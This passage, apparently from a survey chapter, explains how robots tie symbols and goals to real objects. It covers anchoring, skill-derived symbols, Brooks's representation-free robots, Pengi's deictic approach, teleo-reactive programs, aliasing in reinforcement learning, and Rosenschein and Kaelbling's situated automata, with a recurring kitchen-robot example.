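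For a kitchen robot, the condition seems unnecessary. Its owner wants the model to contain In(cup, sink) when the cup is in the sink, and doesn't mind if a programmer helped. But the objection is right that the robot's categories come from the examples, biases and success criteria that people chose for it. Those are the things to check if the robot mistakes a bowl for a cup.

### Keeping a symbol attached to one object

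If the plan concerns one particular cup, the robot has to recognise cups and also keep the symbol cup1 attached to that cup as it goes in and out of view. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, define anchoring as linking a symbol to the percept of the object it names and maintaining that link over time. A percept is what the sensors deliver about one object, such as a region of the image with its colour and shape.

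The link is a data structure called an anchor. It contains the symbol, the matching percept and an estimate of the object's properties, such as its position. There are three basic operations:

- Find creates an anchor by matching the symbol's description, such as "white cup on the table", to a percept.
- Track updates the anchor while the object stays in view.
- Reacquire restores the link after the object has been out of view.

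Coradeschi and Saffiotti tried the scheme on an aircraft that watches traffic and on an office robot.

Two identical cups can be enough for a robot to lose the link between a symbol and its object. Suppose a guest has drunk water from cup1, and the robot has to put that cup in the sink and leave the clean ones out. The Find step matches the description of cup1 to the only cup on the table and stores the cup's position. While the robot is turned away to clear the sink, someone puts an identical clean cup on the table. When the robot turns back, one cup is 5 cm from the stored position and the other is 20 cm away.

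Both cups fit the description, so Reacquire has only their positions to go on. If the programmer assumed normally distributed position errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the nearer cup is

exp((20² − 5²) / (2 × 10²)) ≈ 6.5

times as likely to be cup1, which gives it a probability of 0.87 if the two were equally likely to begin with. But perhaps the person who brought the clean cup pushed the used one aside to make room. The robot then puts the clean cup in the sink, adds In(cup1, sink) to its model and stops. The plan was valid and the cup detector made no mistake.

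The cups differ only in their history, so a closer look at the table wouldn't help. The robot would have to keep cup1 in view the whole time, or ask somebody. Karlsson, Bouguerra and colleagues note that in complex environments it is often ambiguous which percept belongs to a symbol. How much this matters depends on the wording of the goal. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, extend their formalism to indefinite references. Either cup will do if the goal is to have a cup in the sink. But if the goal is to have the guest's cup there, checking each image separately for a cup inside the sink's coordinates isn't enough, because no single image shows which cup is the guest's.

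### Symbols derived from the robot's own skills

In an anchoring system, people still choose the predicates. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez showed in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018) how to derive them from what the robot can do. The robot starts with a fixed set of skills, such as grasping an object or opening a door. For each skill o, let Pre(o) be the set of low-level states in which the robot can use it, and Eff(o) the set of states in which it can end. In the simplest case, where a skill ends doesn't depend on where it began. Skill o₂ can then always follow skill o₁ exactly when

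Eff(o₁) ⊆ Pre(o₂).

A plan will work if the starting state is in the first skill's precondition set and each later skill's precondition set contains every state the earlier skills could lead to. So the planner needs symbols for the sets used in these tests and can ignore all other differences between states. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proved that such symbols are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether a robot can carry out any given sequence of its skills. They also extended the method to uncertain outcomes by replacing the sets with probabilities, and had a physical robot learn its symbols from its sensor data and plan with them.

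Each symbol comes with a test for whether the current state belongs to its set, and the robot can learn that test by trying the skill and recording where it works. The robot itself therefore stores and runs something like an interpretation function, whereas in STRIPS, readers had to supply the meaning of AT.

Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, points out that the representation depends on the agent's skills, so adding new skills must produce a new representation. He proposes alternating between learning skills and building symbols. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies the method to skills that a robot discovered for itself, but leaves to future work skills with disjunctive preconditions, which can be used in either of two quite different situations.

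A more serious limit for goals is that the symbols mark only differences that affect what the robot can do. If the robot grasps, carries and releases cups and bowls in the same way, its symbols may not distinguish them, so it may be unable to represent In(cup, sink). The designer can add a symbol for the goal, but then has to supply a test for whether it holds, which was the original problem.

*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) works in the opposite direction, starting with predicates that people chose, such as HandEmpty(robot), and learning skills that produce particular changes in them. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations.

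### Whether learned vectors refer to anything

A neural network's internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about the vectors in language models. They argue that what matters is referential grounding, which a state has if it is about something in the world. Harnad instead proposed sensorimotor grounding, a link to sensing and acting. Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that Harnad's remedy solves neither the symbol grounding problem nor the vector grounding problem.

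On their account, a state refers to cups if it carries information about cups and a selection process, such as evolution or training, kept it because it carries that information. They think training on human feedback can provide this kind of selection for a language model, since people judge its answers partly by whether they are true of the world.

A kitchen robot that earns reward for cups in sinks also seems to have such a history. But if its training ended before the white bowl arrived, a state that tracked white things would have earned the same reward as one that tracked cups, so the history doesn't settle whether the robot's state refers to cups or to white things. Harnad's categorical representations are ambiguous in the same way.

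*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) replies by asking what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding matters for a robot with a goal whether or not the robot understands anything, because a robot whose internal state tracks white things may put the bowl in the sink.

Anders Søgaard gives a different answer, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls a compelling solution if it is right. Words for things that are closely connected in our minds also tend to be close together in a language model's vector space. If the two structures match, a word's position among its neighbours could fix what it stands for. A rich enough structure would rule out many of the alternative readings that a handful of formulas allows, such as the crate in the lorry. But it can't distinguish things that have the same relations to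 everything else. This is nearly true of two identical cups side by side on a table, so picking out the guest's cup still requires a causal link to that cup, which an anchor is meant to maintain.

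## Robots that act without a stored model of the world

Shakey's programs stored a description of its rooms and used it to plan. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that stored no such description. If a robot stores no symbol for a cup, nobody has to keep the symbol connected to the real cup, but the robot still needs something that makes it approach cups and not bowls.

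### Brooks's conclusion and his hypothesis

*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the approach Brooks was reacting against, in which Shakey and two other early robots sensed the world, built a model of it, planned inside the model and then acted. The robots spent most of their computing time on perception and model-building. They moved very slowly and needed specially prepared surroundings in which almost nothing changed. One of them, the Cart at Stanford, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's complaint that researchers had come to expect a one-to-one correspondence between things in the world and items in the agent's representation.

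Brooks's best-known paper, *Intelligence without representation* (1991), starts from the premise that researchers should build up intelligence in small steps, with a complete working system at each step, and test each system in the real world, because in a simplified one they can fool themselves about which problems they have solved. After several years of working this way, Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world get in the way of very simple intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, sensing it again whenever it needs to know something. He added a much bolder hypothesis, that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulk of any intelligent system.

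The robots support the conclusion because they got around ordinary offices without a central model, but they were too simple to test the hypothesis. Brooks's main argument for the hypothesis was that evolution took billions of years to produce insects and only a few hundred million more to get from insects to people. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and react. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an ability that evolved quickly may still depend on representations.

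### One robot, three layers

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, sensed distances with a ring of sonars. Its control program consisted of three layers of small machines that passed numbers to one another. Brooks got each layer working before he added the next, and the lower layers kept running beneath the new ones.

1. The bottom layer avoids collisions. It treats every sonar echo as an object pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If a chair is half a metre to the left and a wall is one metre to the right, the forces are 4 and 1, and the robot moves right. A separate machine stops the robot when something is directly ahead.
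2. The middle layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading, adds this as an attraction to the repelling forces, and sends the motors the result in place of the bottom layer's own command.
3. The top layer explores. It looks for distant open space and replaces the random heading with one that leads there. The avoidance forces may push the robot off this course, so the top layer measures how the robot has actually moved and corrects the heading.

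If a visitor steps into Allen's path, the robot swerves and then returns to its course. The top layer detects only that the robot has left its course, and no part of the program identifies the obstacle as a visitor.

The robot Allen's goal is hard to identify. Brooks held that a robot's purpose is implicit in its layers and that no process needs to choose among stored goals. The closest thing Allen has to a goal is the heading in its top layer, which lasts until the robot arrives. Allen stores no rule against bumping into people. It avoids them because they reflect sound, and it would treat a heavy curtain that reflects little sound as open space.

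The same holds for robots with more specific tasks. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, sketches a can-collecting robot in which the module that moves the hand takes over when the image stops flowing past and a streak of red appears. The robot has no symbol for a can. An engineer has decided that a red streak is a good enough sign of one, so the robot may also reach for a red mug. The correspondence between sensed features and the goal still exists, but the engineer has built it into the trigger conditions and the wiring, where it is harder to find than in a written rule.

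### Situated and embodied

Researchers in this movement often use the terms "situated" and "embodied" together. An agent is situated if its current surroundings directly influence what it does, without an abstract description in between. It is embodied if it has a body, so that its actions immediately change what it senses. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, adds that a situated agent always has particular materials and other agents around it, and that an embodied agent is in one place, with limited experience and finite abilities.

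Brooks described an airline reservation system as situated, because it responds to requests as they come in, but it has no body. A paint-spraying robot in a factory has a body but is not situated, because it goes through the same motions whatever is in front of it.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that the agents need bodies. He proposes operating systems and databases as environments, partly because software agents are much cheaper to build and experiment with. For such an agent, the command that lists a directory can serve as a sensor and the command that moves a file as an effector.

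This change of environment, though, makes it much easier to connect what the agent senses to what its goal specifies. When the agent lists a directory, the operating system returns names, and each name already belongs to one file. An agent with the goal "report.txt is in the archive" therefore doesn't need a file detector the way a kitchen robot needs a cup detector. The difficulty returns if the goal is to archive the files that the user no longer needs, because a directory listing doesn't show which files those are.

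### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Etzioni's files have names, but *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that works without naming the objects it deals with. The program plays a video game in which the player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees try to sting it. The penguin or a bee can kick an ice cube, which slides until it hits something and kills any bee or penguin it strikes.

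Pengi uses deictic representation, in which the program picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. One of its entities is the-bee-I-am-attacking. Different bees fill this role at different times, and Pengi treats whichever bee fills it the same way. For a kitchen robot, the-cup-I-am-holding would work similarly. A conventional planner would instead give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and keep a record of where it is.

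The part of Pengi that decides what to do is made only of logic gates and has no memory. Its visual system keeps markers on a few important objects and can check, for example, whether anything lies between two of them. Agre explains that Pengi has just enough state to keep track of what matters.

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and Chapman describe a situation in which no ice cube is lined up with the bee. A planner would produce a four-step plan: go to the left of a cube, kick it so that it stops against a second cube, go round to the top of the first cube, and kick it at the bee. Pengi may make the same four moves, but it decides on each one afresh. It makes the last kick because a cube is now lined up with a bee, not because step four comes after step three, and if the bee has flown off, it does something else.

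Agre reports that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time, though it had the advantage of seeing the whole board at once. It also did silly things in situations its builders hadn't wired it for.

Agre and Chapman chose Pengi's categories themselves. Agre admits that the theory doesn't settle how broad a category should be, for instance whether it should cover only cups or any container that the agent is eating or drinking from. For the kitchen robot, the theory therefore doesn't settle whether a bowl counts. The hyphenated names are only for human readers. Nothing inside the program connects the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty with the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach, although both refer to the same cup.

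Agre argues that for agents like this, objective identity is "rarely a help, usually a hindrance". That is true for bees, because it doesn't matter which one the agent kills, but not for a robot that has to wash the guest's cup and leave an identical clean one alone. Once the robot puts the guest's cup down, the cup is no longer the-cup-I-am-holding, and a visual marker can stay on it only while it is in view.

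### Goal conditions tested continuously

Nils Nilsson, who had helped to write STRIPS, looked for a way to keep Pengi's responsiveness without losing the explicit goal. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposes programs that are ordered lists of rules,

K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …, Kₘ → aₘ,

where each K is a condition and each a is an action. The robot performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true, and continues only as long as that rule remains the first true one. K₁ is the goal, and a₁ is to do nothing. The programmer works backwards from there. For the kitchen robot, the list might be:

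1. In(cup, sink) → do nothing
2. Holding(cup) ∧ At(robot, sink) → release the cup
3. Holding(cup) → move towards the sink
4. At(robot, cup) → grasp the cup
5. True → move towards the cup

If the robot drops the cup on the way, rule 3 stops applying and rule 4 or 5 applies instead. If someone else puts the cup in the sink, the robot stops, and it starts again if someone takes the cup out.

Nilsson calls a program universal if at least one condition is always true and every action, continued while its rule applies, normally brings about a condition higher in the list. A universal program always reaches its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution. It still reaches it despite occasional errors, as long as actions usually have their normal effects. Nilsson and colleagues tried such programs on simulated robots that pick up bars and build structures with them.

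Anyone can read the goal of such a program in its first line, which is impossible with Allen. But Nilsson assumes that perception can determine whether each condition is true, and testing a condition continuously doesn't make the test more accurate. If the detector mistakes a white bowl in the sink for the cup, the robot does nothing while the cup stands on the table. If a pot hides the cup in the sink, the robot judges rule 1 false and sets off to find a cup it has already delivered. Nilsson lets conditions refer to a stored model as well as to current readings, and the robot would need one in this second case.

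### What happened when such agents had to learn

Designers wrote all of these programs by hand. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, combined deictic representation with reinforcement learning, so that the agent also had to learn where to look. What such an agent represents depends on the state of the world s and on c, the current placement of its markers:

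internal state = P(s, c).

The same state of the world can produce several internal states, depending on where the agent looks, and different states of the world can produce the same internal state. Whitehead and Ballard showed that this perceptual aliasing can cause harm beyond leaving the agent uncertain.

In their example, the world is a corridor of eight positions, s₀ to s₆ and then the goal, where the agent receives a reward of 5,000. The agent can move left or right, and the discount factor is 0.8. Positions s₂ and s₅ look the same, so the agent learns a single value v for both. Suppose it always moves right and learns each position's value from that of the next. The discounted value is 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 from s₅ and 0.8³v from s₂, which is three steps before s₅. If both values count equally, v = (4,000 + 0.512v)/2, or about 2,688.

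| Position | Steps to the goal | True value | Value with s₂ and s₅ confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 5 | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| s₃ | 4 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| s₄ | 3 | 3,200 | 2,151 |
| s₅ | 2 | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| s₆ | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

At s₃, the position on the left now seems better than the one on the right, so the agent turns back, away from the goal. It then reaches s₅ less often, the shared value falls, and moving right looks better again. Whitehead and Ballard found that the agent keeps switching between policies, even if it starts with the best one. The agent could act correctly without telling the two confused positions apart, since moving right is correct in both, but it needed to tell them apart to learn.

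The lion algorithm deals with internal states that stand for several different situations by having the agent look around before it acts. After each physical action, the agent makes four perceptual moves, such as shifting a marker to a green block, and so collects up to five internal states for the same state of the world. It acts on the one with the highest value, and resets that value to zero if it proves too high. In a deterministic world, an ambiguous internal state will eventually be overvalued, while one that always corresponds to the same prospects eventually stops being overvalued.

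Whitehead and Ballard tested this on piles of four simulated blocks, with a reward for picking up the green one. The agent had two markers, a 20-bit input, eight physical actions and six perceptual ones. Over 200 runs of 1,000 piles each, it went from nearly always giving up after 30 steps to finishing in just under 12 on average, about a quarter more than the optimum. It still failed on about 10% of the hardest piles, those with three blocks on top of the green one. To succeed, it had to learn from the reward to keep a marker on the green block, because the input then included the height of the stack above that block.

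This worked because some placement of the markers showed everything the agent needed. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop, which their agent couldn't do. It also couldn't learn to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because even four markers can't show all nine letters at once. Chapman had already solved that problem with Blockhead, a hand-built circuit of 152 gates described in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Blockhead's vision system read the blocks' properties directly from the simulator's data, so it didn't have to recognise anything.

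Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, compared deictic and ordinary representations on the same task of uncovering and picking up a green block. They deliberately did not tune the agents' perceptions and actions to the task. The agent with the ordinary representation saw every block under an arbitrary name. The two deictic agents each had a movable focus and one extra marker. The "focused" agent saw the colour of only the block in focus, while the "wide" agent saw the colour of each marked block. The larger of the two test worlds contained an extra block, included only as a distraction.

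| | Named blocks | Deictic |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, smaller world | 5,760 | 1,200 |
| Underlying states, larger world | 172,800 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, smaller world | about 10 billion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Possible observations, larger world | about 3 trillion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Actions | 5 or 6 | 12 |

Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to learn better, especially in the larger world, where the number of observations they could make did not grow. But with neural networks that received some recent history, the deictic agents learned worse than the agent with named blocks, and adding a block widened the gap. The best deictic solution took nine actions, compared with four for the agent with named blocks, but further experiments ruled out this difference as the cause. The problem came from exploration, because a learning agent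 has to try random actions, and a random shift of focus changes what "pick up" will do next.

When the researchers changed "pick up" so that it always took the top block of the stack in focus, the deictic agents learned as fast as the other agent in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one. The changed action gave them a workable policy that required no memory.

More memory didn't solve the problem when the agent used the original actions. Suppose the agent is looking at the table, shifts its focus to "red", and sees a red block. The block may be on top of the green one or somewhere else, and the agent can't tell which from its history. It could have found out by looking at the green block first and then moving its focus up, but it does that reliably only once it has learned a good policy. Finney and colleagues conclude that the agent needs its history to learn a good policy,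 but that the history is useful only if the agent already has one.

The result probably differs from Whitehead and Ballard's because the agents' senses were designed differently. Whitehead and Ballard's agent had an input for the number of blocks above a marked one, which determines whether to clear the stack or to grasp. Finney and colleagues' agents had to work this out from where they had looked. A deictic agent can learn which of its available features matter to the goal, but it learns this much more easily if a designer has included the feature it needs.

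### What a robot without concepts cannot do

Kirsh agrees with Brooks on many points. He accepts, for example, that people can do a jigsaw puzzle largely by eye, because the shapes of the pieces show where they go. But he objects to Brooks's hypothesis about the bulk of intelligence, which he interprets as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts.

To have a concept in Kirsh's sense, an agent must be able to recognise a property that different things share and consider that other things might have it too. An agent with the concept "red" understands that apples and paint can both be red. Concepts also let an agent judge that an object is one it has met before. A trigger that fires at a streak of red doesn't give an agent these abilities.

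Kirsh argues that several kinds of activity need concepts, because what the agent currently senses doesn't determine what it should do. These include predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against things out of sight, following a new recipe, and working out how to rearrange a refrigerator to make room for a pot. The kitchen robot can put cups in the sink without any of this, as long as a cup is in view. If its owner says "from now on, treat the blue bowls like the cups", it has to combine a property and a kind of object that nobody had wired together. (Later robots take such instructions through language models, which a later section covers.)

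Kirsh also doubts that Brooks's robots work without representation. The robots contain many wires whose signals vary with properties of the world, such as the edges of objects. If varying with a property is enough to represent it, the robots have many representations, but they lack symbols that a program can combine into new statements.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks rejected the criticism that he had allowed no representation at all. He had meant to exclude the traditional kind, a central model with a symbol for each object, and he accepted partial models that serve a particular task. One of his group's robots, Toto, built a map by recording landmarks as it wandered through offices, then used them to find its way back. Each landmark in the map was a small process that helped steer the robot, so Toto had no separate planner that read the map.

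Brooks continued to reject explicit representations of goals inside the machine. He thought an observer could still legitimately describe a robot as having beliefs and goals, and he credited Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling with a way to make such descriptions exact. In their approach, the designer works with a formal account of what the machine's states mean, but the finished machine runs without that account.

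## Situated automata and correspondences proved by the designer

Brooks credited an account that Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed at SRI International, which had built Shakey under an earlier name. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts two views of what it takes for a machine to know a fact. On the usual view, the machine stores a sentence stating the fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. On Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment.

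### Knowledge as correlation

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), define this relation for any variable x inside the machine, such as a bit of memory. Let x(s) be the variable's value when the world, including the machine, is in state s. Then x carries the information that p if p is true in every possible world state where x has that same value:

s ⊨ K(x, p) if and only if s′ ⊨ p for every possible s′ with x(s′) = x(s).

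A machine in internal state v knows exactly what is true in all the world states compatible with v. Which world states are possible depends on how the environment and the machine work, so the designer needs a model of both to list them.

Knowledge in this sense obeys the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, which Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, set out for systems of this kind. The value of x sorts the possible world states into groups, one for each value, and the machine knows p if p is true throughout the current group. Writing Kp for K(x, p), the axioms follow from this:

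- Kp → p. The actual world state belongs to the current group.
- (Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → Kq. If p and p → q are true throughout the group, so is q.
- Kp → KKp. All the world states in a group share that group, so if the machine knows p in one of them, it knows p in all of them.
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If p fails somewhere in the group, the machine lacks knowledge of p in every world state of the group.

*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) points out that none of this requires the machine to store a sentence. But the definition has the odd consequence that a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows, including every theorem of mathematics. Rapaport, in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, summarises three ways of avoiding this "logical omniscience" in theories of human knowledge. Fagin and colleagues don't object to it here, because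 they use the concept only for a designer's reasoning about a system. The machine can't use knowledge in this sense to answer questions.

### One bump sensor and one bit of memory

Suppose a small robot moves along a row of three squares in a kitchen. The sink is beside square 2, and there is a wall just past square 3. The robot has a bump sensor, which reads 1 when it touches the wall from square 3 and 0 otherwise. It also has one bit of memory, which starts at 0. It begins on square 1 or square 2, facing the wall, and follows three rules:

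1. If the memory is 1, stay still.
2. If the memory and the bump sensor are both 0, roll forward one square.
3. If the memory is 0 and the bump sensor reads 1, back up one square and set the memory to 1.

| Bump sensor | Memory | Compatible world states | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | On square 1 or 2, before touching the wall | It isn't touching the wall. It doesn't know whether it is at the sink. |
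| 1 | 0 | On square 3 | It is touching the wall and is not at the sink. |
| 0 | 1 | On square 2, after touching the wall | It is at the sink. |
| 1 | 1 | None | This combination never occurs. |

A robot that starts on square 2 is at the sink without knowing it, because its internal state would be the same on square 1. When it returns to square 2 after touching the wall, the bump sensor again reads 0, but now the robot knows where it is. It has no sensor for sinks, and the word "sink" appears only in the designer's table.

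The memory bit has this meaning partly because of how the robot moves. If rule 3 moved the robot back two squares instead of one, a memory of 1 would mean that the robot was on square 1. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that, in general, the information in an internal state depends on the rest of the system, including the part that chooses actions.

### From a description of the world to a circuit

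The table shows meanings worked out from the states of a finished machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, also work in the other direction, starting with the meanings the designer wants and deriving a machine whose states have them.

For the bump robot, the designer might want a memory of 1 to mean "at the sink" and a memory of 0 to make no claim. Let M(v) be the set of world states that fit the intended meaning of memory value v, and M_in(u) the set that fits sensor reading u. For any set of world states φ, let S(φ) be the set of states that can come next, and let R(φ) be the most specific memory value whose meaning is true throughout φ. The memory starts at R(φ₀), where φ₀ is the set of possible starting states, and its update rule is

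f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v))).

When the sensor reads 1 and the memory is 0, the intersection contains only states on square 3. The robot backs up, so S gives square 2, and R sets the memory to 1. When the sensor and memory are both 0, the robot could roll onto square 2 or square 3, so R leaves the memory at 0. Once the memory is 1, the robot stays at the sink and the memory stays at 1.

Induction shows that the memory is always right, provided the sensor readings are. The memory's starting value is right because R gives a value that is true in every possible starting state. If the memory and the sensor reading are both right at one step, the world is in the intersection, so the next world state is in the set that S gives, and the value from R is true throughout that set.

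A compiler called Ruler derived such circuits automatically from descriptions of the environment. A 1994 survey page, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes Kaelbling's illustration, in which the programmer declares that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. Ruler then produces a circuit that contains no statement about rain or ground but has an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet.

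A designer can therefore fully formalise and prove a correspondence, and the robot can run without the formalisation or the proof. This also makes the robot faster, because logical inference, which can take a long time, happens before the robot starts, and each update of the finished circuit takes a fixed time. Rosenschein and Kaelbling reported that Ruler worked on several small examples, but warned that a programmer could easily write descriptions that Ruler would take far too long to process.

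### Compiling a goal

Ruler produces the circuitry for perception, and a second compiler, Gapps, produces the circuitry for action. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes how Gapps compiles a circuit from a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The three basic kinds of goal are do(a), to perform action a now; ach(p), to make p true; and maint(p), to keep p true once it is.

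Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a cup and has the goal

maint(holding cup) ∧ ach(at sink).

The robot has one output for its wheels and one for its gripper. The programmer supplies two reduction rules:

- maint(holding cup) reduces to do(gripper closed).
- ach(at sink) reduces to do(wheels stop) if the robot is at the sink. Otherwise it reduces to do(wheels forward) if the robot is facing the sink, and to do(wheels turn) if it isn't.

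The compiler then works as follows:

1. It turns each "do" into a condition paired with an action. For do(wheels forward), the condition is "always", and the action sets the wheels to forward and leaves the gripper blank, which allows any value.
2. It adds the conditions from each "if". The goal ach(at sink) now has three pairs, for stopping, rolling forward and turning.
3. For "and", it combines every pair for one goal with every pair for the other. Two actions can merge if, for each output, they agree or at least one leaves it blank. Here all three combinations merge.
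4. It builds a circuit that tests the conditions and outputs the action for the first true one.

| Condition | Wheels | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| At the sink | Stop | Closed |
| Not at the sink, facing it | Forward | Closed |
| Not at the sink, not facing it | Turn | Closed |

The finished circuit contains the table but not the goal or the rules. Its size is fixed, so it delivers an action within a fixed time. Gapps is built on Rex, a language for specifying digital circuits in Lisp-like code. The tests for conditions such as "facing the sink" are also Rex circuits. Kaelbling found Gapps very useful for writing navigation programs for SRI's mobile robot.

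If the goal left out maint(holding cup), the gripper column would be blank. Gapps gives any remaining blank an arbitrary value, so the robot might drop the cup on the way. Goals can also conflict. If a robot has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms, the program for each tool sends the wheels in a different direction, so Gapps can't merge the actions. The programmer then has to add a rule, such as fetching the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

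Kaelbling reports a proof that whenever one of the circuit's conditions is true, the action "leads to" the goal, provided the programmer's rules are sound. For ach(p), this means only that the action is consistent with p eventually becoming true. A robot that carried the cup round the kitchen table forever would qualify, because at every step it could still go to the sink later. Kaelbling acknowledges that this seems too weak, but saw no good way to define progress for all domains at once. (Nilsson's universal programs do require progress, and leave the programmer to ensure it.)

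### What the proofs assume

Suppose someone leaves a chair on square 3 of the bump robot's track. The robot bumps into it from square 2, backs up to square 1 and sets its memory to 1. It isn't at the sink, although the designer proved that a memory of 1 means it is. By definition, a robot can't know something false, so the error is in the designer's list of possible world states. Once the list includes chairs, a memory of 1 is compatible with both square 1 and square 2, so the robot no longer knows whether it is at the sink, even though nothing inside it has changed.

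Sensor noise has a similar effect. Suppose the bump sensor always detects the wall but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the steps when the robot isn't touching anything. After a false alarm, the robot backs up from the wrong square, so a memory of 1 no longer guarantees that it is at the sink. It is still good evidence. A robot starting on square 1 has to avoid two false alarms, and one starting on square 2 has to avoid one. If the two starts are equally likely, the probability that the robot is at the sink when its memory is 1 is

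(0.99² + 0.99)/2 ≈ 0.985.

Rosenschein and Michal Irani therefore developed a probabilistic version of the theory. Combining components was the difficult part. In the original theory, another component can add knowledge but never remove it, because it can only narrow the set of compatible world states. In the probabilistic version, another component can also make a proposition less probable. If the robot also has a clock, and the clock shows that the bump came before the robot first moved, the bump must have been a false alarm, and the probability of being at the sink drops from 0.985 to 0. Rosenschein and Irani's solution used what they called stable probabilities: the designer asserts bounds on how probable a proposition is, given partial information about the agent's state. A prototype compiler derived circuits from these assertions.

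Gapps also assumes that the goal is known in advance. Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggest giving the robot a permanent goal of following orders, with a rule for each type of order. Alternatively, the robot can interpret the reduction rules as it runs, which puts symbolic goals back into the machine. They define goals that change in terms of information: x has the goal p if

K(x, p → N),

where N, for "Nirvana", is a fixed top-level goal. This lets the designer reason about goals and knowledge with the same tools, but it counts too much as a goal. Since p → N is true whenever p is false, a robot that knows there is no cup in the oven has the goal of a cup in the oven. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that a contradiction always counts as a goal, and say that in practice they are interested only in non-trivial ones.

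The theory's most demanding assumption for a robot with a camera is that the designer can state what the inputs mean. This is easy for a bump sensor but very hard for an array of pixels. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used their theory to analyse two existing algorithms that recognise objects by matching image features to a model. They understood the algorithms better afterwards, but did not learn how to extend them to less constrained settings or how to compile a description of objects into a circuit that recognises those objects.

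### When the controller is learned

Kaelbling's *A Formal Framework for Learning in Embedded Systems* (1989) turned to agents that learn how to behave. One reason, given in Kaelbling's appendix to the 1990 report, is that programmers often learn a great deal about a robot's sensors and motors while debugging it, and would save time if the robot could learn this by itself. In one example, a robot with two light sensors earns reward when the average light increases, so it has to learn to turn towards the brighter side. The programmer writes an initial internal state, a rule for updating that state after each reward, and a rule for choosing actions from it, without having to say what any particular state means.

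The learning agent can still act within a fixed time, as long as its learning rule does a bounded amount of computation per step. But "correct" now means that the agent's actions maximise expected reward, and which actions do so depends on how many future steps the designer counts. In one of Kaelbling's examples, an agent chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a loop that gives a reward of 6 just before returning to the start. The first loop is better if the designer counts fewer than five steps, and the second is better for five or more.

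A learning agent is unlikely to be correct even in this sense, because it would have to act optimally from the start. Kaelbling therefore measures its regret, the expected reward it loses by acting suboptimally. Regret is an average, so the designer no longer has a guarantee about every possible world state.

The correlational definition still applies to a learned controller, since each of its internal states is compatible with some set of world states. But the designer didn't choose those sets and has no proof about them, and they can change as the agent learns. If the bump robot learned to back up two squares, its memory bit would no longer mean "at the sink".

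Once training stops, verification can restore some of the lost guarantees. For a machine as small as the bump robot, the designer can again list the world states compatible with each internal state, whether a person or a learning algorithm produced the rules. Programs called epistemic model checkers automate this kind of check for finite systems. Neural networks usually have too many internal states to list, but verification programs can sometimes prove that a trained network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range. Suppose a network steers the kitchen robot using two numbers, the distance and direction to the sink. A verifier might prove that the network stops the wheels whenever the distance is below 10 cm. Combined with an accurate model of how the robot moves, such proofs can also show that the robot never hits the wall. This is a guarantee about action, like the one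 Gapps gave, and it can be stronger.

The proof covers only the two numbers, so something else has to make them correspond to the sink. If the network's input were a camera image instead, the designer would need a formal description of every image that shows a cup in the sink, and nobody has one. Verifiers of image networks therefore often prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to a particular image's pixels don't change the output. A network that detects white blobs could pass that test as easily as one that detects cups.

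## Labelling functions and reward machines

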